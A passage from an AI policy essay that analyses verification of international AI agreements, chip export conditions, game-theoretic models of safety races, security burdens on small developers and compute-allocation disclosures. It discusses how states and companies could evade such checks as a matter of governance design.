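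The amendment would still let the department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. That seems right, since it is much easier to record chips when they are new than to reconstruct the list years later.

A more basic weakness of export conditions is that a government can attach them only to chips it is willing to sell. The same defence bill would ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, and Chinese developers would then depend more on Huawei, smuggled chips and data centres abroad. Techkoll reports that Jensen Huang of NVIDIA told senators that China should have access to earlier generations of chips so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure. NVIDIA would profit from this, but it is true that Washington cannot use chip sales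 to bargain with a country that buys no American chips.

Selling chips to China under safety conditions wouldn't be simple either. The rebuilding.tech proposal excludes adversaries such as China and Russia because they might defeat the security measures. Export conditions are therefore best suited to countries that want American chips and have no strong reason to break into them.

### Mutual verification between states

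China, or any other country that can manage without American chips, will accept a common minimum only by agreement. Each government would then want evidence that the other is complying.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, considers how states could verify agreements covering AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. It identifies six largely independent layers of verification. One is the security features built into the chips. Two more use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, such as network recorders and power sensors. The last three depend on people, for example through programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers.

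People can supply evidence that equipment can't. An engineer who works at a data centre that the government never declared knows that it exists, even though sensors on declared chips don't reveal it. Staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work can also reveal what a training run was for, which a FLOP count doesn't show.

The point of using several layers is that a cheat has to defeat all of them. Suppose each layer has a 50% chance of catching a particular violation, independently of the others. The chance that all six miss it is:

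0.5^6 ≈ 1.6%

If one side secretly defeats the chips' security features, five layers remain and the chance of a miss rises only to about 3%. The agreement could still work despite a serious flaw in any one technology, so it is reasonable to start before every technology is perfect.

This calculation underestimates the chance of a miss if the layers fail together. An undeclared data centre would avoid all three kinds of equipment, and a government that watched its engineers and imprisoned anyone who talked might block most of the evidence from people. In the worst case, the six layers would protect only as well as two independent ones, and the chance of a miss would be 25%. A better way to find hidden sites would reduce this risk, but a fourth sensor on the same declared chips would not.

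Baker and colleagues also warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies, and that the system would need safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Ben Harack and colleagues, analyses several possible international agreements and ways to verify each. The choice of agreement makes a large difference to the evidence that inspectors need:

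| What the states promise | Evidence that would be most useful | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Certain data centres will not train models | Power sensors and network recorders at those sites | Train somewhere else |
| No training run will exceed a compute limit | A complete list of chips, plus recomputation of declared runs | Use hidden chips, or disguise one run as several |
| Developers will test every large model before release | Signed test results and the hash of the model in use | Choose weak tests, or use a model without releasing it |
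| Developers will protect their weights from theft | Inspections, staff interviews and attestation | Prepare for the inspection |

Promises about a few named sites are the easiest to verify, and the other state would still learn something useful from them. Both sides could also practice on them before attempting a general limit.

The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board has also published a brief on verifying frontier AI, though the brief doesn't commit any government to anything.

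Arms control offers some reason for hope, because it shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks when both want an agreement. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia to each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year, and both carried out inspections for years. But the inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Checks can't hold an agreement together after one side loses interest. Chips may also be harder to inspect than missiles, because a missile base contains a small number of large objects, while a data centre may hold hundreds of thousands of chips that a software update can switch to different work.

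### Some exported chips, or all new ones?

A government could require verification features only in chips exported to countries where smuggling or misuse is most likely, or in every new data-centre chip, including those used domestically. Huizenga's amendment allows for the first approach by letting the Commerce Department set different requirements for different regions and buyers.

| | Some exported chips | All new data-centre chips |
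|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Selected foreign buyers | Every buyer of new chips from participating countries |
| How soon | About a year for software-based location checks | Several years if the chips need new hardware |
| Best use | Detecting smuggling | Verifying a minimum that applies to everyone |
| Likely way around it | Buy through a country with looser conditions, or from another supplier | Use old chips, or chips from a country that hasn't joined |
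| Main political cost | Foreign buyers see the checks as discrimination | Domestic companies pay for them too, and any abuse could affect everyone |

Targeting particular countries makes sense against smuggling, because a chip in a US company's data centre in Ohio is less likely to end up in China. It also limits the damage if the feature turns out to have a flaw. But it creates poor incentives, because a buyer in a targeted country gets a chip with an extra burden, while a competitor in a neighbouring country may get the same chip without it. Smugglers will also move to wherever the conditions are weakest.

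Targeting leaves out the developers that a common minimum most needs to cover. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute would escape most of the checks at home. Asking a foreign start-up to prove how it trained a small model while exempting the world's largest clusters would be hard to defend on safety grounds.

Comprehensive coverage would also make a treaty easier to negotiate, since both sides would already have used the checks and neither could claim that the other had singled it out. Location checks are nearly ready, so governments could reasonably start by requiring them on exports, and later put any hardware for verifying safety rules into all new chips. Starting with location checks carries a risk, though, because foreign buyers may come to see every security feature as an American tracking device and refuse the later ones too.

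### Whose rules, and whose chips?

A US bill to require location tracking in exported chips damaged trust in China even though it hadn't passed. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "back door" risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator's notice mentioned US lawmakers' calls for such tracking. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors and, in an August post, argued against kill switches in principle.

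The objection is partly about security and partly about sovereignty. A government that runs its hospitals, banks or army on foreign chips doesn't want another state to know where those chips are, let alone be able to turn them off. An ally may feel the same. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that badly calibrated mandates could erode the trust that American dominance in chips depends on.

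One option is to use the chips only for verification, without remote disabling. Another is to offer governments better chips in exchange for verification, which they might consider a good deal. Huizenga's amendment asks the department to recommend looser export controls for countries whose chips carry the security mechanisms.

Neither answer would satisfy a rival such as China, which would be relying on American chips, American firmware and an American decision about what counts as a violation. Mutual verification avoids some of this reliance because each side can build its own machines to repeat the declared work and place sensors on the other's data centres. Both governments would have to accept the same intrusion. They would also need to agree in advance on who investigates an alarm, since a verdict from one government's inspectors would not persuade anyone else.

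China's official position leaves some room for a shared minimum standard. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. American conditions on exported chips clearly conflict with these principles. But the initiative also supports testing AI systems according to their level of risk, and discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. A jointly run system of tests and inspections might fit those aims, although supporting an institution in general is much easier than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

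The US government would face the same difficulty. So far it has written tracking rules only for chips abroad, but an agreement with China would also require sensors in US states such as Ohio and Tennessee. If the US offered to accept those sensors, it would learn whether China objects to verification itself or only to American control of it.

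## Would a common minimum make every developer safer, including small ones?

Even if every country agreed to the same minimum, it would still have to be worth its cost to developers. The fourth claim in the chain was that everyone is safer when no developer can gain an advantage by skipping precautions. This is probably true of large developers, if the precautions work and somebody enforces them. Small developers also benefit when large ones are more careful, but they could be worse off if they have to pay for the same safeguards. No study appears to have measured either effect for AI, so the arguments rely on simple models and the experience of other industries.

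### Why two developers might both skip safeguards

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to pay for safeguards, such as better security and more testing. The safeguards cost 4, in any unit. A developer that skips them causes an expected loss of 3 to itself and 3 to the other, for instance through an accident that turns customers against AI in general. The numbers are invented, but they produce a common pattern:

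| | B pays for safeguards | B skips them |
|---|---|---|
| A pays for safeguards | A loses 4, B loses 4 | A loses 7, B loses 3 |
| A skips them | A loses 3, B loses 7 | A loses 6, B loses 6 |

A saves 1 by skipping, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both skip and each loses 6. If both had paid, each would have lost only 4. Economists call this a collective action problem.

A penalty can change the choice. If a regulator catches a careless developer with probability p and then imposes a penalty F, skipping costs an extra pF on average. Since skipping saves 1, a developer does better to pay for the safeguards when:

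pF > 1

The penalty F has to exceed 2 if the chance of detection p is 50%, and 20 if it is 5%. A regulator can make up for weak detection with heavier penalties, but only up to what a company can pay. False alarms also weaken the deterrent. If the regulator wrongly punishes careful developers with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)F > 1, so a regulator that punished careful and careless developers equally often would not deter anyone, however large its fines.

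By this standard, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is too small. A company that skipped a safeguard with a net cost of $2 million would still save $1 million after paying the fine. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine would be $150 million, which outweighs any smaller saving. Lost customers and bad publicity would add to the penalty in both places.

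The game also shows when a law would be unnecessary or harmful. If the safeguards cost 2, both developers would buy them without a law, because each would avoid a loss of 3. If they cost 7, a law would leave both worse off. The same would happen if they cost 4 but prevented only half the harm, because each developer would lose 7 instead of the 6 it would lose without safeguards. At a cost of 4, the safeguards would have to prevent two thirds of the harm for the developers to break even.

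These sums leave out everyone who isn't a developer. If each careless developer also caused the public an expected loss of 20, the rule would be worth having even if it left both developers worse off.

### When trust is enough, and when it isn't

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, analyse a general version of this game in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They find that a developer is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the others to do the same, if everyone gains more from shared caution or loses more from shared carelessness, and if it has less to lose by being the only careful developer or less to gain by being the only careless one. A fine works mainly by making carelessness less profitable.

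Trust makes no difference in the game above, because skipping saves 1 whatever the other developer does. It starts to matter if customers avoid a developer that is less careful than its rival. Suppose A loses an extra 2 in sales when it skips safeguards and B doesn't. A then loses 5 by skipping and 4 by paying, as long as B pays. If B skips, A still does better to skip too. If A thinks B will pay with probability t, A should pay when:

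4t + 7(1 − t) < 5t + 6(1 − t), or t > 50%

This is close to the situation Shavit describes, in which competitors would all prefer to test more but fear that someone will secretly undercut them. Chips that only prove compliance might be enough here, since each developer could see that the other was complying. In the original game, proof without a penalty would not change either developer's choice.

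Developers also make these choices repeatedly. If each takes precautions only as long as the other does, a developer that skips them saves 1 once and then loses 6 instead of 4 in every later round. The threat of that later loss works only if the other developer notices the skipped precautions. Askell and colleagues add that very fast progress could make AI development more like a one-off choice, which would weaken the threat.

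They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from being first, don't all cut corners on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers already penalize those companies for unsafe products. Their analysis assumes that being first is at least moderately valuable in AI, and they acknowledge that it may not be.

### What changes in a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of an AI race in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes how it works. Each developer has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Safety slows the developer down:

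score = capability − safety

Each developer's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Suppose A has a capability of 0.8 and B has 0.6. If B takes no precautions, it scores 0.6, and A can choose a safety level of just under 0.2 and still win. The chance of disaster is then just over 80%.

With a common minimum safety level of 0.5, B's score falls to 0.1, so A can be much more careful, raising its safety to just under 0.7, and still win. But if only A has to meet the minimum, A can score at most 0.3, and B wins without taking any precautions. In this model, exempting a developer is safe only if it is so far behind that it would lose even when exempt.

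More recent modeling supports the case for checking what rivals are doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two firms facing a shared risk of disaster keep racing if the risk is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. The finding about the level of risk matches the game above, in which a developer that expected to lose more than 4 from its own carelessness would pay for safeguards voluntarily.

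*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a penalty that comes from customers rather than a regulator. If a team is caught being careless, nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. This threat deters a company with a lot of business to lose more than one with little.

Researchers call the burden that safety measures place on developers the "safety tax" or "alignment tax". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures it by how complicated a method is to implement and how much it reduces a model's general abilities, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt methods with a low tax. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) emphasises the computing power and time that safety work takes. In the two-developer game the tax is 4. If researchers could get it below 3, developers would adopt the safeguards without being forced to,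 so lowering the tax can partly replace enforcement.

Some dispute that developers are trapped in a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build AI with broadly human-level abilities isn't in a participant's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race too. If this is right, giving developers better information might achieve more than fining them.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Neither the level of risk nor the participants' attitudes to risk had the predicted effect. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind explained the unsafe choices better. This suggests that reliable evidence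 of a rival's caution could help discourage unsafe development, though company boards may behave differently from participants in an experiment.

### The weakest member

The winner's precautions matter most in a race between developers, but the most careless developer can matter more when the risk is theft, because a thief needs to steal from only one of them.

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose ten developers hold equally capable models, and each has a 5% chance of losing its weights to a thief in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is:

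1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

If all ten improve their security and get their risk down to 1%, the chance falls to about 10%. But if nine do this and one stays at 20%, it is:

1 − 0.99^9 × 0.8 ≈ 27%

The careless developer now accounts for most of the risk. Even if nobody could steal from the other nine, the chance of a theft would still be 20%. Reducing only the careless developer's risk, to 5%, would bring the total down to 13%.

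Other industries have adopted common rules for this reason. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), describes how power companies depend on one another to keep the grid stable. In 1965 a failure in Ontario cut off power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The industry then adopted voluntary standards, which some companies didn't fully follow. After a larger blackout in 2003, Congress made the standards enforceable. Banks and shops developed common security rules for card payments after widespread fraud.

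AI developers aren't connected the way power companies are, so the comparison works only for models equally worth stealing. A thief gains little from a small company's customer-service model. The calculation also holds only if nobody has published an equally capable open-weight model. With the best open model about three months behind in December 2026, good security may keep criminals from getting a given level of ability for only a few months.

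### What a small developer could gain

A small developer probably can't afford to build a data centre that would withstand a state's hackers, but it might be able to rent part of one. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that companies supplying computing power take on four roles: securing the infrastructure, recording how much compute customers use, verifying customers' identities and some facts about their work, and restricting access for those who break the rules. Governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and can refuse them boarding, and banks look for money laundering.

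Sharing a secure site makes security much cheaper for each developer. Suppose a highly secure site costs $20 million a year to protect, regardless of how many customers use it. If 40 developers shared it, each would pay $500,000 instead of the full amount. The cloud company can also do some of the record-keeping, because it already measures its customers' usage to bill them.

Even in a secure building, a developer has to decide which employees can use the weights, and a thief with a stolen password may look like one of them. In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought that cloud companies would need access to a customer's data and code to verify details such as the training data or whether a test had been run. Attestation could eventually make these checks possible without that access.

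A single set of standards could also save small developers effort. Mitch and colleagues found that leading AI companies drew on a patchwork of security standards, and a start-up has fewer people to work out which ones it needs. In health care, the US government supplies templates and interactive tools that help small providers assess their risks. For AI, Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government could share intelligence about attackers, help to vet staff and test companies' defences. This help would be worth more to a company with two security engineers than to Google. US security agencies already test some defence contractors' security for free.

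A small company might also find it easier to sell its models if it could prove that they were safe. IFP, a think tank, compares AI to the market for used cars before odometers, when buyers couldn't tell how far a car had travelled and were reluctant to buy. Suppose customers would pay $10 for a carefully built model and $4 for a carelessly built one. If they think half of all unknown developers are careless, they will offer the average, $7. A careful start-up with costs of $8 can't survive at that price, but it could charge up to $10 if it had proof that customers trusted. A famous company needs such proof less, since customers already know its name.

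However, proof of compliance is useful only if the checks behind it are reliable. Mitch and colleagues cite tests of the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle card payments. Some tools did not consistently detect known weaknesses, and companies with serious unresolved problems sometimes received certificates.

### What it could cost

Many compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. If security staff, audits and paperwork cost $2 million a year, that is 20% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 million, but 0.02% for one with $10 billion. Mitch and colleagues report that many small US firms, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see the security rules for defence contractors as a serious barrier to entry. Some have given up defence work or never tried to get it. The government offers them free advice and training where it can't relax the requirements.

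Renting secure infrastructure could also make developers dependent on a few suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out AI chips and also build or invest in AI models, so a start-up's competitor could hold the records of its compute use and be able to cut it off. If few clouds qualified as secure enough, they could also raise their prices. Heim and colleagues expect their proposal to have only a limited effect on competition, because it targets customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This should reassure small start-ups more than medium-sized developers trying to catch up. A regulator could require cloud companies to keep customer records away from their own AI teams, and let customers appeal before losing access.

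Common safeguards can also fail together. Suppose ten developers each use a different filter to block dangerous requests, and each filter has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, there is almost no chance that all ten fail at once. If they all use the same filter, there is a 1% chance that all ten fail, which would leave customers with no safe model to switch to. The same applies to a flaw in a verification feature that every chip shares.

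Rules can avoid shared flaws by specifying the result and letting each company choose how to achieve it. But Mitch and colleagues found that flexible rules require companies to assess their own risks and write their own security plans, which many small firms don't have the staff to do. Exact instructions are easier to follow but give everyone the same weaknesses. A reasonable compromise, which the payment card rules already allow, would be to publish a standard set of safeguards for companies that want one and let the others prove that their own methods are just as effective.

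### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies get their regulator to serve their interests, for example through rules that only they can afford to follow. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios column.

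According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks objects in particular to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He argues that this is about 100 times below the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, so the rules would also cover smaller developers, which would find the costs harder to absorb.

The worry about small developers is reasonable. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting enough H100s for a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. But the comparison with 10^27 FLOP, Sacks's figure for the frontier, is misleading. The largest known training run used about half that much, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26, so a threshold of 10^27 would not cover any of them.

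Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would also exempt small companies. Its rules would apply above 10^25 FLOP only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development, so the start-up with the $14 million training run would be exempt. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". California and New York have similar revenue conditions, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute how well these conditions protect them.

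The charge is more convincing for medium-sized and open-weight developers. A company with $600 million in AI revenue would face many of the same fixed costs as Anthropic. A duty to keep weights secret would also prevent a covered developer from releasing open models, which are cheap competition for companies like Anthropic. Legislators should ask for separate evidence that each such duty reduces risk.

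Some critics want regulation but don't want Amodei to design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial pressure can lead to a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's objection is a good reason to have independent experts set the tests and thresholds.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval. In the two-developer game, liability would work well if courts made a careless developer pay for all the harm it caused. Skipping safeguards would then cost 6, so both developers would pay 4 for them, and no regulator would have to choose a threshold.

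But a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer could afford only 0.5 of the 3 it owed the other developer, skipping the safeguards would cost it 3.5, which is still less than the safeguards would cost. Askell and colleagues warn that a large AI accident could cost more than the company or its insurer could cover. Liability makes sense for ordinary harm, but it is a weak defence against a catastrophe, and it would deter small companies least because they go bankrupt sooner.

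### What other industries' rules show

Mitch and colleagues compared US security rules for industries including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Their clearest lesson is that companies often don't follow rules that nobody checks. The US health department at first relied mostly on providers to assess their own compliance. When it began to audit a sample of them, it found widespread violations. The Defense Department also let contractors certify themselves until audits in 2019 found contractors without basic protections such as multi-factor logins. Many contractors now need an outside assessment.

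Voluntary schemes seem to work better when a regulator backs them. Askell and colleagues compare two industry programmes, one for US nuclear plants and one for chemical companies. Experts generally consider the nuclear programme more successful, possibly because the government's nuclear regulator can monitor it and impose meaningful penalties.

Enforcement also requires enough inspectors. The health department at one point had only 60 investigators to enforce rules covering more than a million organisations. AI should be easier to oversee, since a few dozen inspectors could get to know every frontier developer.

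Mitch and colleagues then outline four approaches for AI security. The ratings are their judgements, not measurements:

| Approach | Developers covered | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | All that build high-risk models | High | High |
| Approval for government use | Those that want government customers | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Those that join | Medium to low | Low |
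| Self-regulation with government help | Those that choose to take part | Low | Low |

The voluntary approaches are cheaper but do little about the most careless developers, who are probably the least likely to join. If nine careful developers joined and the one with a 20% risk of theft stayed out, the overall risk of theft would still be 27%. An industry body might also write lenient rules. For example, an official review found that the power industry's cybersecurity standards didn't fully cover a leading standards body's recommendations.

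All this is better evidence about how to make companies comply than about whether compliance makes them safer. Mitch and colleagues couldn't establish which rules produced the best security, because companies publish too little about how secure they are. They also spoke to relatively few people working at AI companies.

### Exempt small developers, or include them?

A variation on the first game shows why neither choice is satisfactory. Suppose the large developer is the same as before, but a careless small developer causes only a tenth as much harm, or 0.3 to itself and 0.3 to the large one. Full safeguards cost each of them 4, while basic safeguards run by a cloud company would cost the small developer 0.5 and prevent all the harm it causes.

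| Rule | Large developer loses | Small developer loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Full safeguards for the large developer only | 4.3 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Full safeguards for both | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Full safeguards for the large one, basic ones for the small one | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The small developer does best when the law applies only to its large rival. Full safeguards for both would prevent every accident but leave the small developer poorer than it would be with no rule. Basic safeguards for both give the lowest total cost, by a small margin. If they cost more than 0.6, exempting the small developer would be better.

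This assumes that small companies cause little harm, but one with a frontier model can cause as much as a large company. Suppose two of the ten developers in the theft example are small. If they are exempt and each has a 20% risk of theft, while the other eight are at 1%, the chance of at least one theft is 41%. Lighter duties that cut each small developer's risk to 5% would bring it down to 17%, and full duties would bring it down to 10%. A lower tier for small companies therefore helps, but it still leaves more risk than full duties, which matters if their weights are just as dangerous.

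Mitch and colleagues propose tiers based on training compute instead of company size:

| Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | Protection against state attackers, regular audits, government tests of the company's defences |
| 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP | Basic security standards and a yearly audit |
| Below 10^23 FLOP | Registration, basic standards and self-certification |

They would also limit fines to a fixed share of revenue, such as 2%, to protect small companies. The idea is sound, but the tier boundaries look wrong. The middle tier covers a thousandfold range. A university with 1,000 H100s could enter it after three days of training and need a yearly audit. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would be in the same tier, so they wouldn't have to be protected against state attackers. The lowest tier would make people register even tiny models, and it relies on self-certification,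 which failed in health care and defence.

It would be better to base a developer's duties on its model's measured abilities, and to give smaller companies more help in meeting them. A start-up with a model that could help to design a biological weapon would have to protect it to the same standard as Google, but could get subsidised audits, free security tests and space in a secure cloud.

Some small companies could not meet the full standard even with help. They could sell their model to a company that can protect it, or keep the weights with a secure cloud provider and use them only there. Either option would reduce their independence and might discourage investors, so a strict minimum would still be a barrier for start-ups that want to compete at the frontier.

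## How could such rules start with the chips already in use?

Chips with built-in checks probably won't be widespread until sometime between autumn 2030 and 2035. Until then, a regulator has to work with ordinary chips and with the records that companies keep about them. The AI Futures Project, a research group that wants to slow AI development, published a detailed plan for this in November 2026. Under the plan, which it calls verified compute allocation disclosures, each company regularly reports what it used its chips for, and an outside auditor checks the report.

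### Logging every job

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company keep a database of everything its chips do, measured in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). For each research job, the company would record who ran it, when, on what type of chip, and with what code and data. For inference, it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the answers were later used in training. It would also log its monitoring software, with links to the jobs it monitored.

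The company then converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, because an hour on a new chip can be worth several on an old one. Next, AI systems and staff sort the jobs into "capabilities" work and everything else. Capabilities work is anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also helps with safety. It includes experiments on algorithms, preparing data, training stronger models and any inference that supports this work. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the category precisely. Spare chips, broken chips and new racks not yet in use count as idle.

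Finally, the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The table shows Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure and what the same company might report after moving most of its compute away from capabilities work.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
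| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work takes 66% of the compute before the change and 20% after, because answers that the company later trains on count towards capabilities work.

Each report would also explain the method, estimate the error and describe perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" row. The company would choose these at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute in that row actually went to capabilities work, the chance that none of the 30 descriptions would show it is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If the share were 1%, that chance would be 74% for a single report, but less than 0.1% across all 26 reports in a year. These figures assume that the descriptions are truthful, so somebody has to check them.

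### Checking the log

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) has the auditor confirm that the chips in the log did what the company says they did and that the company isn't using any others.

An auditor can start looking for missing compute by checking whether a company's log entries, including idle time, add up to the total GPU-hours its chips had available. For 100,000 H100s over two weeks, that total is 33.6 million. If the entries came to 32.6 million, the missing million GPU-hours would be enough for about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training, a seventh of the EU's threshold. The auditor also has to confirm the number of chips, for example from purchase records, power bills, cloud companies' invoices and a count on site.

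Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is good enough to enforce a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure. That figure is an untested estimate, and it assumes that companies accept much more intrusive audits than the basic plan requires. In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

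Dean and Larsen worry most that a company will leave computing power out of the log or label capabilities work as something else. A company might do either without telling an outright lie, so they would make it state in each report that it is doing neither. They would first put this statement in the safety framework that California already requires, then move it as soon as possible to financial reports or a regulation with serious penalties. Executives could still lie, and employees could hide things from executives, but a board that is liable for a figure has good reason to check it.

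### From slowing research to enforcing a minimum

The AI Futures Project designed these disclosures to slow AI research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. They would use that year to set up something more durable.

A cap like this wouldn't ensure that any particular model is safe. A developer with 1.7 million H100s could comply and still complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about eight weeks, without testing the model or protecting its weights. A developer could also spend two thirds of its compute on capabilities work while following every EU safety rule.

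The same records would still help enforce a safety minimum. Lifland points out that a rule requiring companies to monitor their models does little good if they can turn the monitoring off on chips that nobody checks. Similarly, if a rule forbids large training runs until certain safeguards are in place, the regulator has to know that none of the company's data centres is doing such a run.

A regulator could also use some of the log entries directly. The pointers from monitoring software would show which jobs had no supervision. The log links internal inference to any AI research jobs it started, so an auditor could check whether a company had respected a waiting period before letting a new model help build the next one.

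A regulator would need to add some fields to Dean and Larsen's log, however. Research entries don't have to name a model, so it's hard to tell which jobs belong to the same training run. One sample entry is a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours, which would be about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP on H100s. A run could therefore cross the EU's threshold in a little over 70 such jobs, none of which would stand out on its own. If each entry included a hash of the weights at the start and end of the job, the regulator could link the jobs and add up their compute. It could then look for a signed test result for the final weights.

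On the other hand, a regulator enforcing a minimum could skip most of the work of separating capabilities work from everything else, which Dean and Larsen find the hardest part to define. A large run needs the same tests whatever its purpose. This would also avoid a drawback of the cap, which counts safety research against a company's allowance if that research makes models more capable.

Enforcing a safety minimum also allows less error than slowing a company down. If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities work might really be using 21%. That is still less than a third of the 66% in the sample, which is good enough for slowing the company down. But 6% of 1.7 million H100s is about 100,000 chips, enough to train an undeclared model with 10^26 FLOP in four weeks. To enforce a safety minimum, a regulator would need much more precise audits,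 or other evidence alongside them.

Some proposals fall between a fixed cap and a safety minimum. IFP's proposal would take effect only if automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk, and would then encourage companies to move resources to safer uses, such as serving customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that a well-run system based on risk would be ideal, but warns that judgements of risk are subjective, which gives a malicious or incompetent government more room to do harm. The same warning applies to the less exact parts of a common minimum. This is a good reason to start with records, since a cap and a minimum both need them and they don't give officials a new power to stop anything.

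### Should regulators verify inference first?

Technical checks can be narrower than disclosures, which cover everything a company does, and researchers disagree about where to begin. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes inference-only verification, in which inspectors confirm that chips are only running permitted models, from training verification, in which they confirm that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP.

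Inference is easier to check than training. The weights don't change, so an inspector can rerun any answer separately, and Anthropic's FlashProve can already prove which model produced a short answer. The inspector also doesn't have to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training.

Such checks may also be available fairly soon. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests several basic restrictions on inference machines, each of which would probably make training on them impractical with current methods. It guesses that the restrictions would take about a year to introduce and that developers would need at least another year to find a way around them, unless AI sped up the search. AI 2040, a plan for an international slowdown, would verify inference first and training later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which describes that plan, puts the monitoring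 technology one to two years away.

Inference-only checks would be most valuable if governments agreed to stop training altogether. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, argues that a pause today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification would let the data centres reopen to serve customers, so governments would give up less by agreeing to a pause.

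Lui objects to putting all or most of the technical and political effort into inference. She doesn't think work on inference is useless, or that everyone should switch to training verification, which is probably harder. Training verification has the advantage that some training could continue under agreed limits.

This objection is strong for a common minimum. A minimum is meant to govern companies that keep training, and in the sample disclosure only a quarter of the compute goes to serving customers and checking for misuse. Inference-only checks would leave the other three quarters to other methods. The checks would cover more after a large reallocation of compute, about 63% in the sample, but a safety minimum doesn't require that reallocation. The line between inference and training can also blur, because reinforcement learning uses large amounts of inference to generate training data.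 A site that only runs approved models might therefore be helping to train a new one elsewhere.

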